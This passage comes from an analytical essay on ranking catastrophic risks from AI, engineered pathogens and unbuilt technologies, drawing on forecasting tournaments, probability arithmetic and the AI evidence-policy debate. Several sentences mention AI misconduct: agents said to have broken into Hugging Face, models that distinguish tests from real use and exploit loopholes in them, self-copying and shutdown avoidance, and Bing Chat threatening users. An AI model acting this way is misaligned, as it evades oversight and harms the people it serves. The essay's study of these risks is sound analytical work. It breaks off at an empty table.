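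A forecaster's ranking of risks deserves more trust than the size of the estimates, because some people apparently give higher numbers than others for every risk. The institute found that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. If someone triples every estimate, the ranking stays the same. This applies only when the same person rates all the risks. It works quite well for the superforecasters, most of whom answered every question in the table, but not for the specialists' columns, which combine about 30 people on AI, 13 on nuclear war and seven on pathogens. If people who study AI risk generally give higher numbers than people who study nuclear war, AI will come first for that reason alone.

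The figures for pathogens also came from a different procedure than those for AI, which participants debated for months in the main tournament. The institute left the pathogen question out of the tournament because it worried that discussing how an engineered disease might kill a tenth of humanity would inspire someone to try it. Participants instead answered the question alone, without giving reasons, in surveys before and after the tournament. Fourteen biology specialists completed the first survey and only seven completed the second.

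The survey procedure could easily affect the order of the risks. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' median for extinction by an engineered pathogen fell by about a factor of ten, although nobody had discussed that question. The fall also appears among those who answered both times, so dropouts don't explain it. For catastrophe, the superforecasters' figure for AI is only 2.7 times their figure for engineered pathogens. The catastrophe estimates moved less between surveys, but a different procedure might still have reversed a gap that small. The 38-fold gap for extinction would probably remain.

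Some of the biological forecasts are also hard to reconcile. In the main tournament, the biology specialists gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity, or about 80 million people, within a five-year period before 2100. But when the institute asked how many biological attacks would kill at least 100,000 people by 2050, their median answer was zero, both for attacks by states and for attacks by others. Superforecasters expected about 0.19 such attacks, or roughly 0.7% a year, which is in line with what an official might estimate from the record since 1945.

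The specialists' answers do not strictly contradict each other, because the dates differ and an engineered pathogen could escape by accident. Williams suggests that the specialists may not have connected their overall estimates to the particular routes, or may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen. If they were including releases by an AI, some of the risk in the pathogen row belongs equally well in the AI row, which complicates any attempt to rank the two.

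The two groups' agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be, because they spent months reading each other's arguments and many had probably read the same books. Toby Ord also ranked AI above engineered pandemics, but he put engineered pandemics far above nuclear war. The superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war was about seven times as likely as extinction by an engineered pathogen, so they did not just copy Ord's ranking, which is the best known.

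The institute also asked participants to divide an extra $10,000 between risks, then the time of 100 new researchers, and then $50 billion in an imaginary world where nobody was yet spending anything on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share of the $10,000 and of the researchers' time, despite their eightfold disagreement about extinction. The one exception was that superforecasters answering after the tournament gave nuclear war the largest share of the $50 billion. Hadshar suggests that they saw AI as underfunded in 2022. That is a judgement about existing spending as well as about risk, so an official in 2026 would have to make it again.

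### Why debate changed so few minds

The experts and superforecasters did not converge, even though participants could earn money by persuading each other. The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would help the two groups agree.

Some of the reasons were practical. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, as saying that the organisers had spread the discussion over 59 questions and that he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Other participants complained in comments on the institute's announcement that replies took a week or more, and one had forgotten his own reasoning by then. One reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

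Karger and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation. People may look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they can't be embarrassed by the outcome in their lifetimes. They say this would make the result less puzzling than if the participants had been Bayesians carefully weighing clues about the future. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

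In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group and only one subject, AI. It recruited 11 specialists who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They had eight weeks to read, argue online and talk on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. At the start, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics. By the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their views.

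The institute looked at several possible explanations for the disagreement. Misunderstanding was probably not the cause, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics also didn't expect AI to stall. They gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%.

The two sides agreed about the first link in the chain of probabilities and disagreed about the later ones. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The sceptics also thought that killing everyone would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI, and were more confident that society would respond in time. Over the next thousand years, however, the forecasts were close. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics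 30%, that AI would have severe effects such as extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. The difference in timing still matters to officials who set budgets, because a danger expected in 2045 calls for very different spending from one expected in 2450.

These answers rested on different starting assumptions. Many sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions of large animals that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. Choosing between these reference classes is the same problem that Narayanan and Kapoor raised about AI. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a way to predict the future.

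One reader of the study argued that when a long argument fails to persuade people with good forecasting records, that is strong evidence against the argument. He said the sceptics had little to lose by raising their estimates to 2%, while many in the concerned group had built their careers and sense of purpose on the danger. His point about motives is fair, but the superforecasters had earned their records on other subjects, and their later results on AI were poor.

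### Looking for a test that would settle it

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the top questions would narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point out of twenty.

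This is less surprising than it sounds. A consistent forecaster's present estimate $P$ has to equal the average of what she would believe after each possible answer:

$$P = q\,P_{\text{yes}} + (1-q)\,P_{\text{no}}$$

where $q$ is the chance she gives to the answer being yes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic is at 0.1%, would go up to 1% if METR found such an AI, and gives that a 5% chance. If METR finds nothing, she has to drop to about 0.05%. A concerned forecaster at 20% would go up to 25% after a finding, which he thinks 60% likely, so he has to drop to 12.5% if there is none. A finding would raise both estimates but widen the gap between them from about 20 percentage points to 24. No finding would narrow it to about 12. Both people have learned something from the test and neither has come close to agreeing with the other.

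If one question could resolve most of the disagreement, the participants would probably have moved closer already by arguing about its likely answer. The institute's researchers searched for useful questions more systematically in *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). They interviewed 21 AI specialists and three superforecasters, and produced 75 questions linked in simplified networks of conditional probabilities. These networks can at least show an official which early events the forecasters consider informative, even if no single event would lead them to agree.

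### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, which summarises its September 2025 check of these forecasts, reports that specialists and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily have been chance. Specialists and superforecasters both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose average score would have ranked at about the third percentile of the participants.

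Both groups expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
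| MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they were not independent. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the specialists by a factor of two to four, which is some evidence that the specialists understood AI progress better, but not much. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65 to one, but that calculation is valid only for independent results.

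The specialists may also just expect technology to move quickly, and their forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than the superforecasters'. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. Someone who always predicts rapid progress will look accurate on AI but not on hydrogen, and an official considering mirror bacteria cannot tell in advance which of the two they will resemble.

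The institute also compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Neither rule would help much with an unbuilt technology. A no-change rule predicts every year that nobody will build it, and is right until the year somebody does. A rule that extends trends can't forecast deaths from mirror bacteria, because there is no trend to extend. Since the forecasters only equalled a simple rule on these questions, they have not yet demonstrated the kind of skill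 an official would want from them, though this doesn't show that human judgement is useless where no rule applies.

The check also found almost no correlation between short-run accuracy and estimates of any of the long-run risks. The organisers had hoped that people who were accurate in the short run would share a view of the long run, so that officials would know whom to believe. With only 38 questions, luck will have affected individual scores a good deal, which could hide a weak connection. But nobody can at present use these scores to choose between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

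### Percentages and odds

The wording of a question may affect the answer more than the evidence does. In the Forecasting Research Institute's main survey of the public, which asked for percentages, the median estimate for human extinction from nuclear war alone by 2100 was 2%. The institute also asked people for odds, giving examples such as a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. The median estimate was then 1 in 15 million for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. A reader commenting on the institute's announcement noted that these estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower than in the percentage version.

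People who see percentages probably think of numbers between 1 and 99, while people who have just read about lightning think of very small chances. Commenters disagreed about whether the format or the examples had more influence. One proposed a new test that would pair percentages with examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and odds with examples of much more common events.

Nobody tested whether specialists and superforecasters would react similarly to a change of format. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought they would react less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader agreed but replied that the effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand instead of a million, their 0.38% estimate for extinction by AI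 would fall to about 1 in 260,000.

If the format lowers every estimate by the same factor, the ranking doesn't change. But the ranking can change if an official combines estimates that different people collected in different formats. For example, a table with estimates for mirror bacteria collected as percentages and estimates for biological weapons collected as odds could reverse the order of the two risks, even if no forecaster had changed their mind.

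### Forecasts that are 25 years old

Researchers need forecasts made decades ago to test whether anyone can forecast decades ahead. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to score. Even a precise forecast can become impossible to check, for example if the government agency that measured the relevant quantity stops measuring it.

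Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, analysed forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The questions concerned things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to borders. Accuracy declined over longer periods in both cases, and it declined faster on topics where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

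So expertise can still improve forecasts 25 years ahead, at least for an existing technology whose makers and costs are well known. The finding is less encouraging for the 2022 tournament, where specialists had almost no overall advantage in the short run. If the same pattern holds there, accuracy will fall quickly. AI may be an exception, because specialists did better on AI progress. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and an unbuilt technology can come into existence in a single experiment.

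Forecasts also go out of date before anyone can score them. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten reports that Metaculus forecasters raised their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI from 6% to 15% between the summers of 2022 and 2023. But when the institute asked a few of its own forecasters again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

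A panel that answers the same questions repeatedly would show whether and when people revise their views. In 2025 the institute announced such a panel on AI progress, along with more work on bioweapons and on how to elicit very low probabilities. Experiments can give feedback even faster, within months. In their 2026 follow-up, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked how well superforecasters and experts had predicted AI's effect on people's laboratory skills. Such a result tests a forecast about one early step towards a biological attack, but not the forecasts of the death toll.

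### What will be known in 2030

Many of the tournament's remaining questions resolve in 2030. One is whether, by then, Nick Bostrom will have affirmed the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. If he does, the result will favour the specialists by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is very weak evidence.

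Questions on which the groups agree can't show which group is more accurate. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and the four nuclear specialists who answered gave 4.5%. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. If no AI catastrophe has happened by 2030, both groups will have been right, since the specialists gave that outcome a 99.65% chance and the superforecasters 99.99%.

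The results will show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight, which nobody yet knows for these subjects. If they are, officials will have a better reason to listen to them about 2040, though 2100 is much further away. The people who are best at predicting AI's abilities also may not be the best at predicting what it will do.

The participants' answers suggest that this second problem is serious. After the tournament, the institute asked some of them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, defining it as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as much. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists' rose from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it. Even a clear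 answer about AGI in 2030 would therefore leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

Evidence about how AI systems behave would probably change forecasts more. The sceptics in the 2023 study said that theoretical arguments had not persuaded them, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 demonstrated some of these abilities, though OpenAI's staff could still stop them. The concerned group said they would worry less if, by 2030, evaluators had found no AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown.

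## Whether a risk should count for less because it is uncertain

Officials often rank a danger lower because "nobody knows how likely this is." People use those words for three different problems: the plausible probabilities may span a wide range, such as 0.001% to 10%; the evidence may be weak; or the harm may be far off. An unbuilt technology tends to have all three problems at once, so people confuse them, but they don't justify the same response. A wide range is no reason to discount a risk, though weak evidence sometimes is. Distance in time matters mostly because officials may be able to act later.

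### The mean and the median

Suppose, with invented figures, that an official has three competing accounts of how an unbuilt technology would behave. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of catastrophe is 10%, an 80% chance that it is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it is 0.001%. Her overall probability is the mean:

$$0.1 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 0.1\% + 0.1 \times 0.001\% \approx 1.08\%$$

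The median is 0.1%, so the mean is more than ten times as high.

Expected loss depends on the mean risk. Suppose 1,000 technologies each have this spread of possible risks. About 100 of them would carry a 10% risk and cause about ten catastrophes between them. Another 800 would carry a 0.1% risk and cause roughly one, and the last 100 would almost certainly cause none. The total is about eleven catastrophes, but an insurer who charged for the median risk of 0.1% would collect only enough to pay for one.

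Now suppose the official is fairly sure that the risk of an equally deadly biological attack is 0.5%. There is a 90% chance that the attack is the bigger risk, because it is bigger under two of her three accounts. Yet the expected number of deaths from the unbuilt technology is about twice as large. Ranking the dangers by which is probably bigger therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by expected deaths.

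A wider spread of estimates doesn't raise the expected loss if the mean stays the same. But people usually state a middle figure and then say how far off it could be, so a wider range implies a higher mean. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with standard deviation $\sigma$, the mean is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times the middle figure. For someone who is 90% sure of being within a factor of three, the mean is about 25% higher than the middle figure. For a factor of ten, it is about 2.7 times the middle figure. The formula breaks down for very wide ranges because the distribution starts to include probabilities above 100%.

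About 93% of the mean in the example comes from the worst account. If the official gave that account a 1% chance instead of 10%, and moved the difference to the middle one, the mean would drop to 0.19% and the attack would rank first. The order changes when the worst account's chance falls to about 4%. That is far larger than the tiny chances in Pascal's wager, but somebody still has to justify it, and the official would do better to spend her time on the worst account's chance than on the other two accounts.

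### Planning for the most likely world

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest run by a charitable funder called the Future Fund, focuses instead on the most likely worlds. It uses a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Assuming that someone builds AGI, they estimated the probability of each of six steps, all needed for an out-of-control AI to cause an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the average estimates gave an 18.7% probability of such a catastrophe.

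The essayist then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the results, an average based on multiplying them instead of adding them. Their ordinary average is roughly 10% to 15%.

So many of the results are low because a high estimate for one step can't make up for a low estimate for another. Six steps at 60% each give a total of nearly 5%. If four steps are at 60%, one is at 10% and the sixth is certain, the total is 1.3%. The essayist concludes that people who use a single estimate for each step have been overestimating the risk, and that "it is more probable than not" that the true risk is below 3%.

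The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that 1.6% is the probability of a catastrophe. If the 5,000 results stand for worlds we might be living in, the overall probability is their ordinary average, for the same reason the insurer has to plan for eleven catastrophes. In the official's example, the geometric mean is 0.1%, the same as the median. A geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine different people's guesses at the same number, because it stops a few very high guesses from dominating. But then the results are a range of opinions, and they can't show that half of all possible worlds are safe. The method also assumes that the answers to the six questions are unrelated, and the essayist admits that it is "incredibly brittle" if they aren't.

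The essay's practical advice, to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world, is better than its headline figure. In a high-risk world, people might give up much of the economic benefit of AGI to prevent a disaster. In a low-risk world, they might treat the risk from AGI as they treat natural pandemics, mostly trusting countries not to take stupid risks and responding on a huge scale if something goes wrong. A policy designed for an average risk may suit neither world. An official can accept this and still use the mean to decide how much of this year's budget the danger deserves, since she has to set the budget before anyone knows which world we live in.

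The essayist also does not treat 1.6% as negligible. Someone whose doctor said that donating bone marrow carried a 1.6% chance of death would have to think very hard about it.

### Disliking unknown odds

People may neglect a danger whose probability is very uncertain for psychological reasons. In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns that each hold 100 balls, every one either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Most people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. Red and black can't both make up less than half of the second urn, so people must be avoiding it because the odds are unknown.

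An official choosing between two projects may do the same. If one project would reduce a well-measured risk and the other would reduce a risk that experts put anywhere between 0.001% and 10%, the first feels like the safer choice and is easier to defend to an auditor, even when both would save the same number of lives on average.

But an official who dislikes unknown odds could apply that dislike to the dangers instead of the projects to reduce them. She might well prefer to live with the danger whose odds are known, and then she should pay more to remove the other. Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther surveyed actuaries about insurance prices and found that the actuaries quoted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was uncertain. A dislike of unknown odds can therefore raise spending on risks from unbuilt technologies if the official is thinking about the danger, or lower it if she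 is thinking about the project. Her dislike is not evidence of the size of the risk in either case.

### How far weak evidence should move an estimate

Weak evidence can be a good reason to discount an alarming claim. The strength of evidence is its likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By Bayes' theorem, a person multiplies her prior odds that the claim is true by this ratio. The table shows the result from three starting points.

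| Starting probability | After evidence with a ratio of 3 | After evidence with a ratio of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 2.9% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 25% | 97% |

Clever people can construct plausible arguments for dangers that aren't real. If they do this a third as often as they do for real dangers, a plausible argument might have a likelihood ratio of about 3, so hearing one should only triple the odds that the danger is real. Someone who started at 1 in 10,000 should move to about 3 in 10,000, and has overreacted if they now say 10%. Hearing the same argument from five more people should hardly change the estimate further if they all got it from the same book. A ratio of 300 would take something like an experiment that almost never gives the observed result unless the danger is real.

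Weak evidence should leave people close to their initial estimate of a risk, which may not be close to zero. Someone who starts at 10% and hears a plausible argument that triples the odds should move to 25%. A lack of good evidence is therefore a reason to rank a danger low only if there is a separate reason to start with a low estimate.

### Why the top of the list is probably too high

Official lists and surveys make the problem worse by comparing many dangers at once. Suppose a funder commissions estimates for ten technologies that all, unknown to anyone, carry the same 1% risk, and each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth. The funder will naturally look at the highest estimate, which will typically be about eight times too high even though no estimator was biased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. If each estimate instead had a 90% chance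 of being within a factor of three, the highest would still typically be nearly three times too high.

The curse affects well-measured risks less than risks from unbuilt technologies, because estimates of the latter are noisier and so more likely to land at the top or bottom of the list. It may partly explain why nanotechnology weapons tied for first place at Oxford in 2008 and then received little attention, though nobody recorded enough of the reasoning to tell.

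The remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is typical for dangers of its kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is noisier. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate should keep a share of its distance from the typical figure equal to

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where $\tau$ measures how much the true risks vary and $\sigma$ how much the estimates err. Suppose a typical danger on the list has a risk of 0.1%, 90% of the true risks are within a factor of ten of that, and someone estimates 10% for one of them. If her error could also be a factor of ten, $w$ is a half and the corrected middle figure is 1%. If her error is only a factor of three, $w$ is about 0.8 and the corrected figure is a little over 4%.

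This correction is a large discount for uncertainty, but the point about the mean still holds because some spread remains afterward. In the first case, the corrected middle figure is 1% but the mean is about 1.6%. The correction also raises unusually low estimates, so Fodor's estimate of 0.0002% for engineered pandemics should go up for the same reason that a noisy 10% should come down.

The hard part is choosing the typical figure. A funder who compares mirror bacteria with all past scares about new technology will start with a much lower figure than one who compares them with invasive species.

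### When a reassuring calculation is wrong

People who discount uncertain dangers are often less suspicious of very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion only gives the chance if its argument is sound. If $f$ is the chance that the argument is flawed, the full probability is

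$$(1-f)\,p_{\text{sound}} + f\,p_{\text{flawed}}$$

where $p_{\text{sound}}$ is the report's figure and $p_{\text{flawed}}$ is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. The second term is then one in a million. The probability is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

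One in a thousand is a fairly low estimate of the rate of serious mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff make errors in about 1% to 2% of drug doses, even though lives depend on them.

Ord and colleagues look for flaws in three places. The calculation may contain a mistake, as when NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. The model may leave something out. Designers at Los Alamos expected the 1954 hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had neglected the contribution of one form of lithium. Physicists at the same laboratory had calculated in 1946 that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere.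 Finally, the underlying theory may be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was warming it.

Their main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. Some people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might produce a clump of "strange matter" that converted everything it touched into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. One paper using this argument put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the paper calculated.

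Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument had overlooked the anthropic shadow, which made the Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. They corrected for this and concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues started from an acceptable loss and calculated how small the risk would have to be. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths in a population of 6.5 billion, the second term in the formula (the chance that the safety argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is) has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be "overly bold" to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, though they said the numbers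 were only illustrations.

Ord and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the chance of disaster when an argument for safety is flawed. When such an argument fails, people are left with whatever they would have believed without it, and most flaws don't turn a safe machine into a dangerous one. For example, correcting the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found lowered the limit on the risk. But Ord and colleagues are right that nobody should claim a risk of one in a billion based on one argument. They praise the black hole analysis for the Large Hadron Collider because it used several: any black holes would evaporate, any that didn't would keep their electric charge, and if both claims were wrong, cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

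The same formula applies to arguments that a risk is high. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one. Suppose someone argues in six steps that a technology carries a 10% risk, and each step has a one-in-ten chance of containing a mistake. The argument then has about a 53% chance of being sound. If the risk is 0.1% when the argument is unsound, the overall probability is about 5%.

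The doubts therefore halve the alarming figure, whereas a much smaller doubt multiplied the reassuring one by a thousand. To bring the 10% down to 0.2%, the official would have to be about 99% sure that the argument was flawed, and the fact that it is long and speculative doesn't justify that much confidence. Halving the figure could still change the ranking, though, if the existing risk it is compared with is 7%.

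### Harm that is a long way off

Governments routinely give less weight to costs and benefits that come later. At 3% a year, a loss in 25 years counts for slightly less than half as much as the same loss today. This makes sense for money, because an official could invest it now and buy more protection later. The same practice is much harder to defend for deaths, since someone who dies in 25 years loses no less than someone who dies now.

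A more practical reason for putting off action on a distant danger is that people will know more about it later. To decide whether to wait, the official needs to know when action would stop being useful, which may be long before the harm occurs. A disaster from mirror bacteria is easiest to prevent before anyone makes them, whereas vaccine factories would remain useful right up to a biological attack and after it.

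The value of waiting can be worked out for the official's earlier example. Suppose that a catastrophe from the unbuilt technology would kill a million people. With the money she has, she can either remove a tenth of that risk or save an expected 500 lives through biological defence. Prevention saves 10,000 expected lives if the risk is 10%, 100 if it is 0.1%, and one if it is 0.001%. The average is 1,080, so prevention is the better choice. (If she had gone by the median, she would have chosen biological defence and saved fewer than half as many.)

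Now suppose researchers could tell her which of the three risks was the true one before she spent anything. She would choose prevention if it was 10% and biological defence otherwise:

$$0.1 \times 10{,}000 + 0.9 \times 500 = 1{,}450$$

The gain of 370 expected lives is the value of the information. It would be zero if she chose the same project whatever the researchers found.

If the research takes five years, she also has to consider the chance $q$ that prevention will no longer be possible by then. She would then fund biological defence instead, so the expected number of lives saved by waiting is $1{,}450 - 950q$. If $q$ is above about 39%, she should fund prevention now. The threshold is lower if the research might not give a clear answer. She could also split the money between the research and the parts of prevention that she couldn't begin later.

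Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, did a calculation of this kind for real dangers, using deliberately simple assumptions. He compared a $7.5 billion programme to track and deflect asteroids with a $1.8 trillion stockpile holding a year's food for everyone on Earth. When he considered only objects from space, the asteroid programme was almost certain to remove more risk per dollar. When he added nuclear war, which food stocks would also help people survive, the stockpile had an 80% chance of being the better buy.

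Perfect information about the risks and the projects was worth about $400 million in the first case and $2 billion in the second. These figures are upper limits, because real research never gives perfect information. Barrett also assumed that the probabilities stay the same over time, which leaves out the harm from acting too late. Research is generally worth more when it has a good chance of changing the decision, which is an argument for studying the dangers whose ranking is most in doubt.

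### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice between acting on AI risks and waiting the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while researchers need time to collect evidence about their effects. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report sets out what researchers know so far to make the dilemma easier, but doesn't recommend particular policies.

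Their own report shows how quickly that can change. Its finding that AI systems could not yet escape human control rests on research published before December 2025, about seven months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff stopped the agents, so the break-in doesn't refute the finding, but an official who relied only on the report would have missed the most relevant incident so far.

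Waiting may not bring better evidence either. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. An official who postpones a decision until the tests are clear assumes that they will become more informative, but they may become less so. The problem is different for mirror bacteria, because the most direct evidence would come from making one.

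Throughout 2025, researchers argued about how much evidence governments should wait for. The argument began with a 2024 article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues wrote that a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that such a standard can make the evidence harder to get.

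Casper and colleagues argue that the existing evidence is biased towards some harms. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also study what they can easily measure, and past data contain no sign of a harm that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it broke apart in 1986. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more evidence, but they warn against treating everyone who makes such calls as part of one camp.

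In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient does for food. Process rules govern how developers go about their work, as nutrition labelling requirements do for food producers. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence and usually cost much less. They list 15 such measures, including registering the most advanced models with the government, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

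Developers might object that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that it would do so only if it persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) took a similar position in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in *Science* that July. They wrote that disagreement among experts can prompt governments to look for ways to produce evidence faster. Beckwith (2025), in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy*, quotes their view that "policy should accelerate evidence generation". Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence based approach to AI policy* adds that governments can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what they don't yet know. Bommasani and Casper were both later in the writing group for the 2026 report.

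By then both sides wanted governments to pay for evidence and to require companies to produce it, and neither thought that weak evidence justified doing nothing. They had not settled when a government should take an expensive step on incomplete evidence. The 2024 article had proposed creating a blueprint of recommended policies for different conditions, but Casper and colleagues called this and the article's other milestones "unworkably vague".

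A usable blueprint would have to name a finding, a response and a deadline. For example, a government might commit to halting the deployment of a model if independent evaluators found that it could copy itself to outside servers and resist being shut down. It might also commit to reviewing that rule after two years if nobody had built a reliable test. The deadline matters because a clear answer may come too late to use. In the worked example, waiting was worthwhile only while the chance of the answer coming too late stayed below about 39%.

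## Whether the risk from AI can be separated from the risk of biological weapons

Ranking AI against biological weapons requires a separate entry for each, but some catastrophes belong in both. Suppose someone used a chatbot to learn how to make a biological weapon, and the weapon killed 200,000 people. Those deaths would have required both the chatbot and the weapon. Willis and colleagues gave AI and pandemics separate chapters in their 2024 assessment, but they also found that AI amplifies existing catastrophic risks, including pandemics. The two risks would also overlap if an AI beyond human control used a pathogen to kill people.

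### Counting the same deaths twice

Suppose, with invented figures, that more than 100,000 people could die in a given year in three separate ways: a 0.3% chance of a biological attack that needs no help from AI, a 1.2% chance of one that succeeds only because of AI, and a 1% chance that an AI beyond human control kills that many people by other means. The total is about 2.5%. The table shows how the ranking depends on where the official counts the AI-assisted attacks.

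| Where she files AI-assisted attacks | Biological weapons | AI | Sum of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
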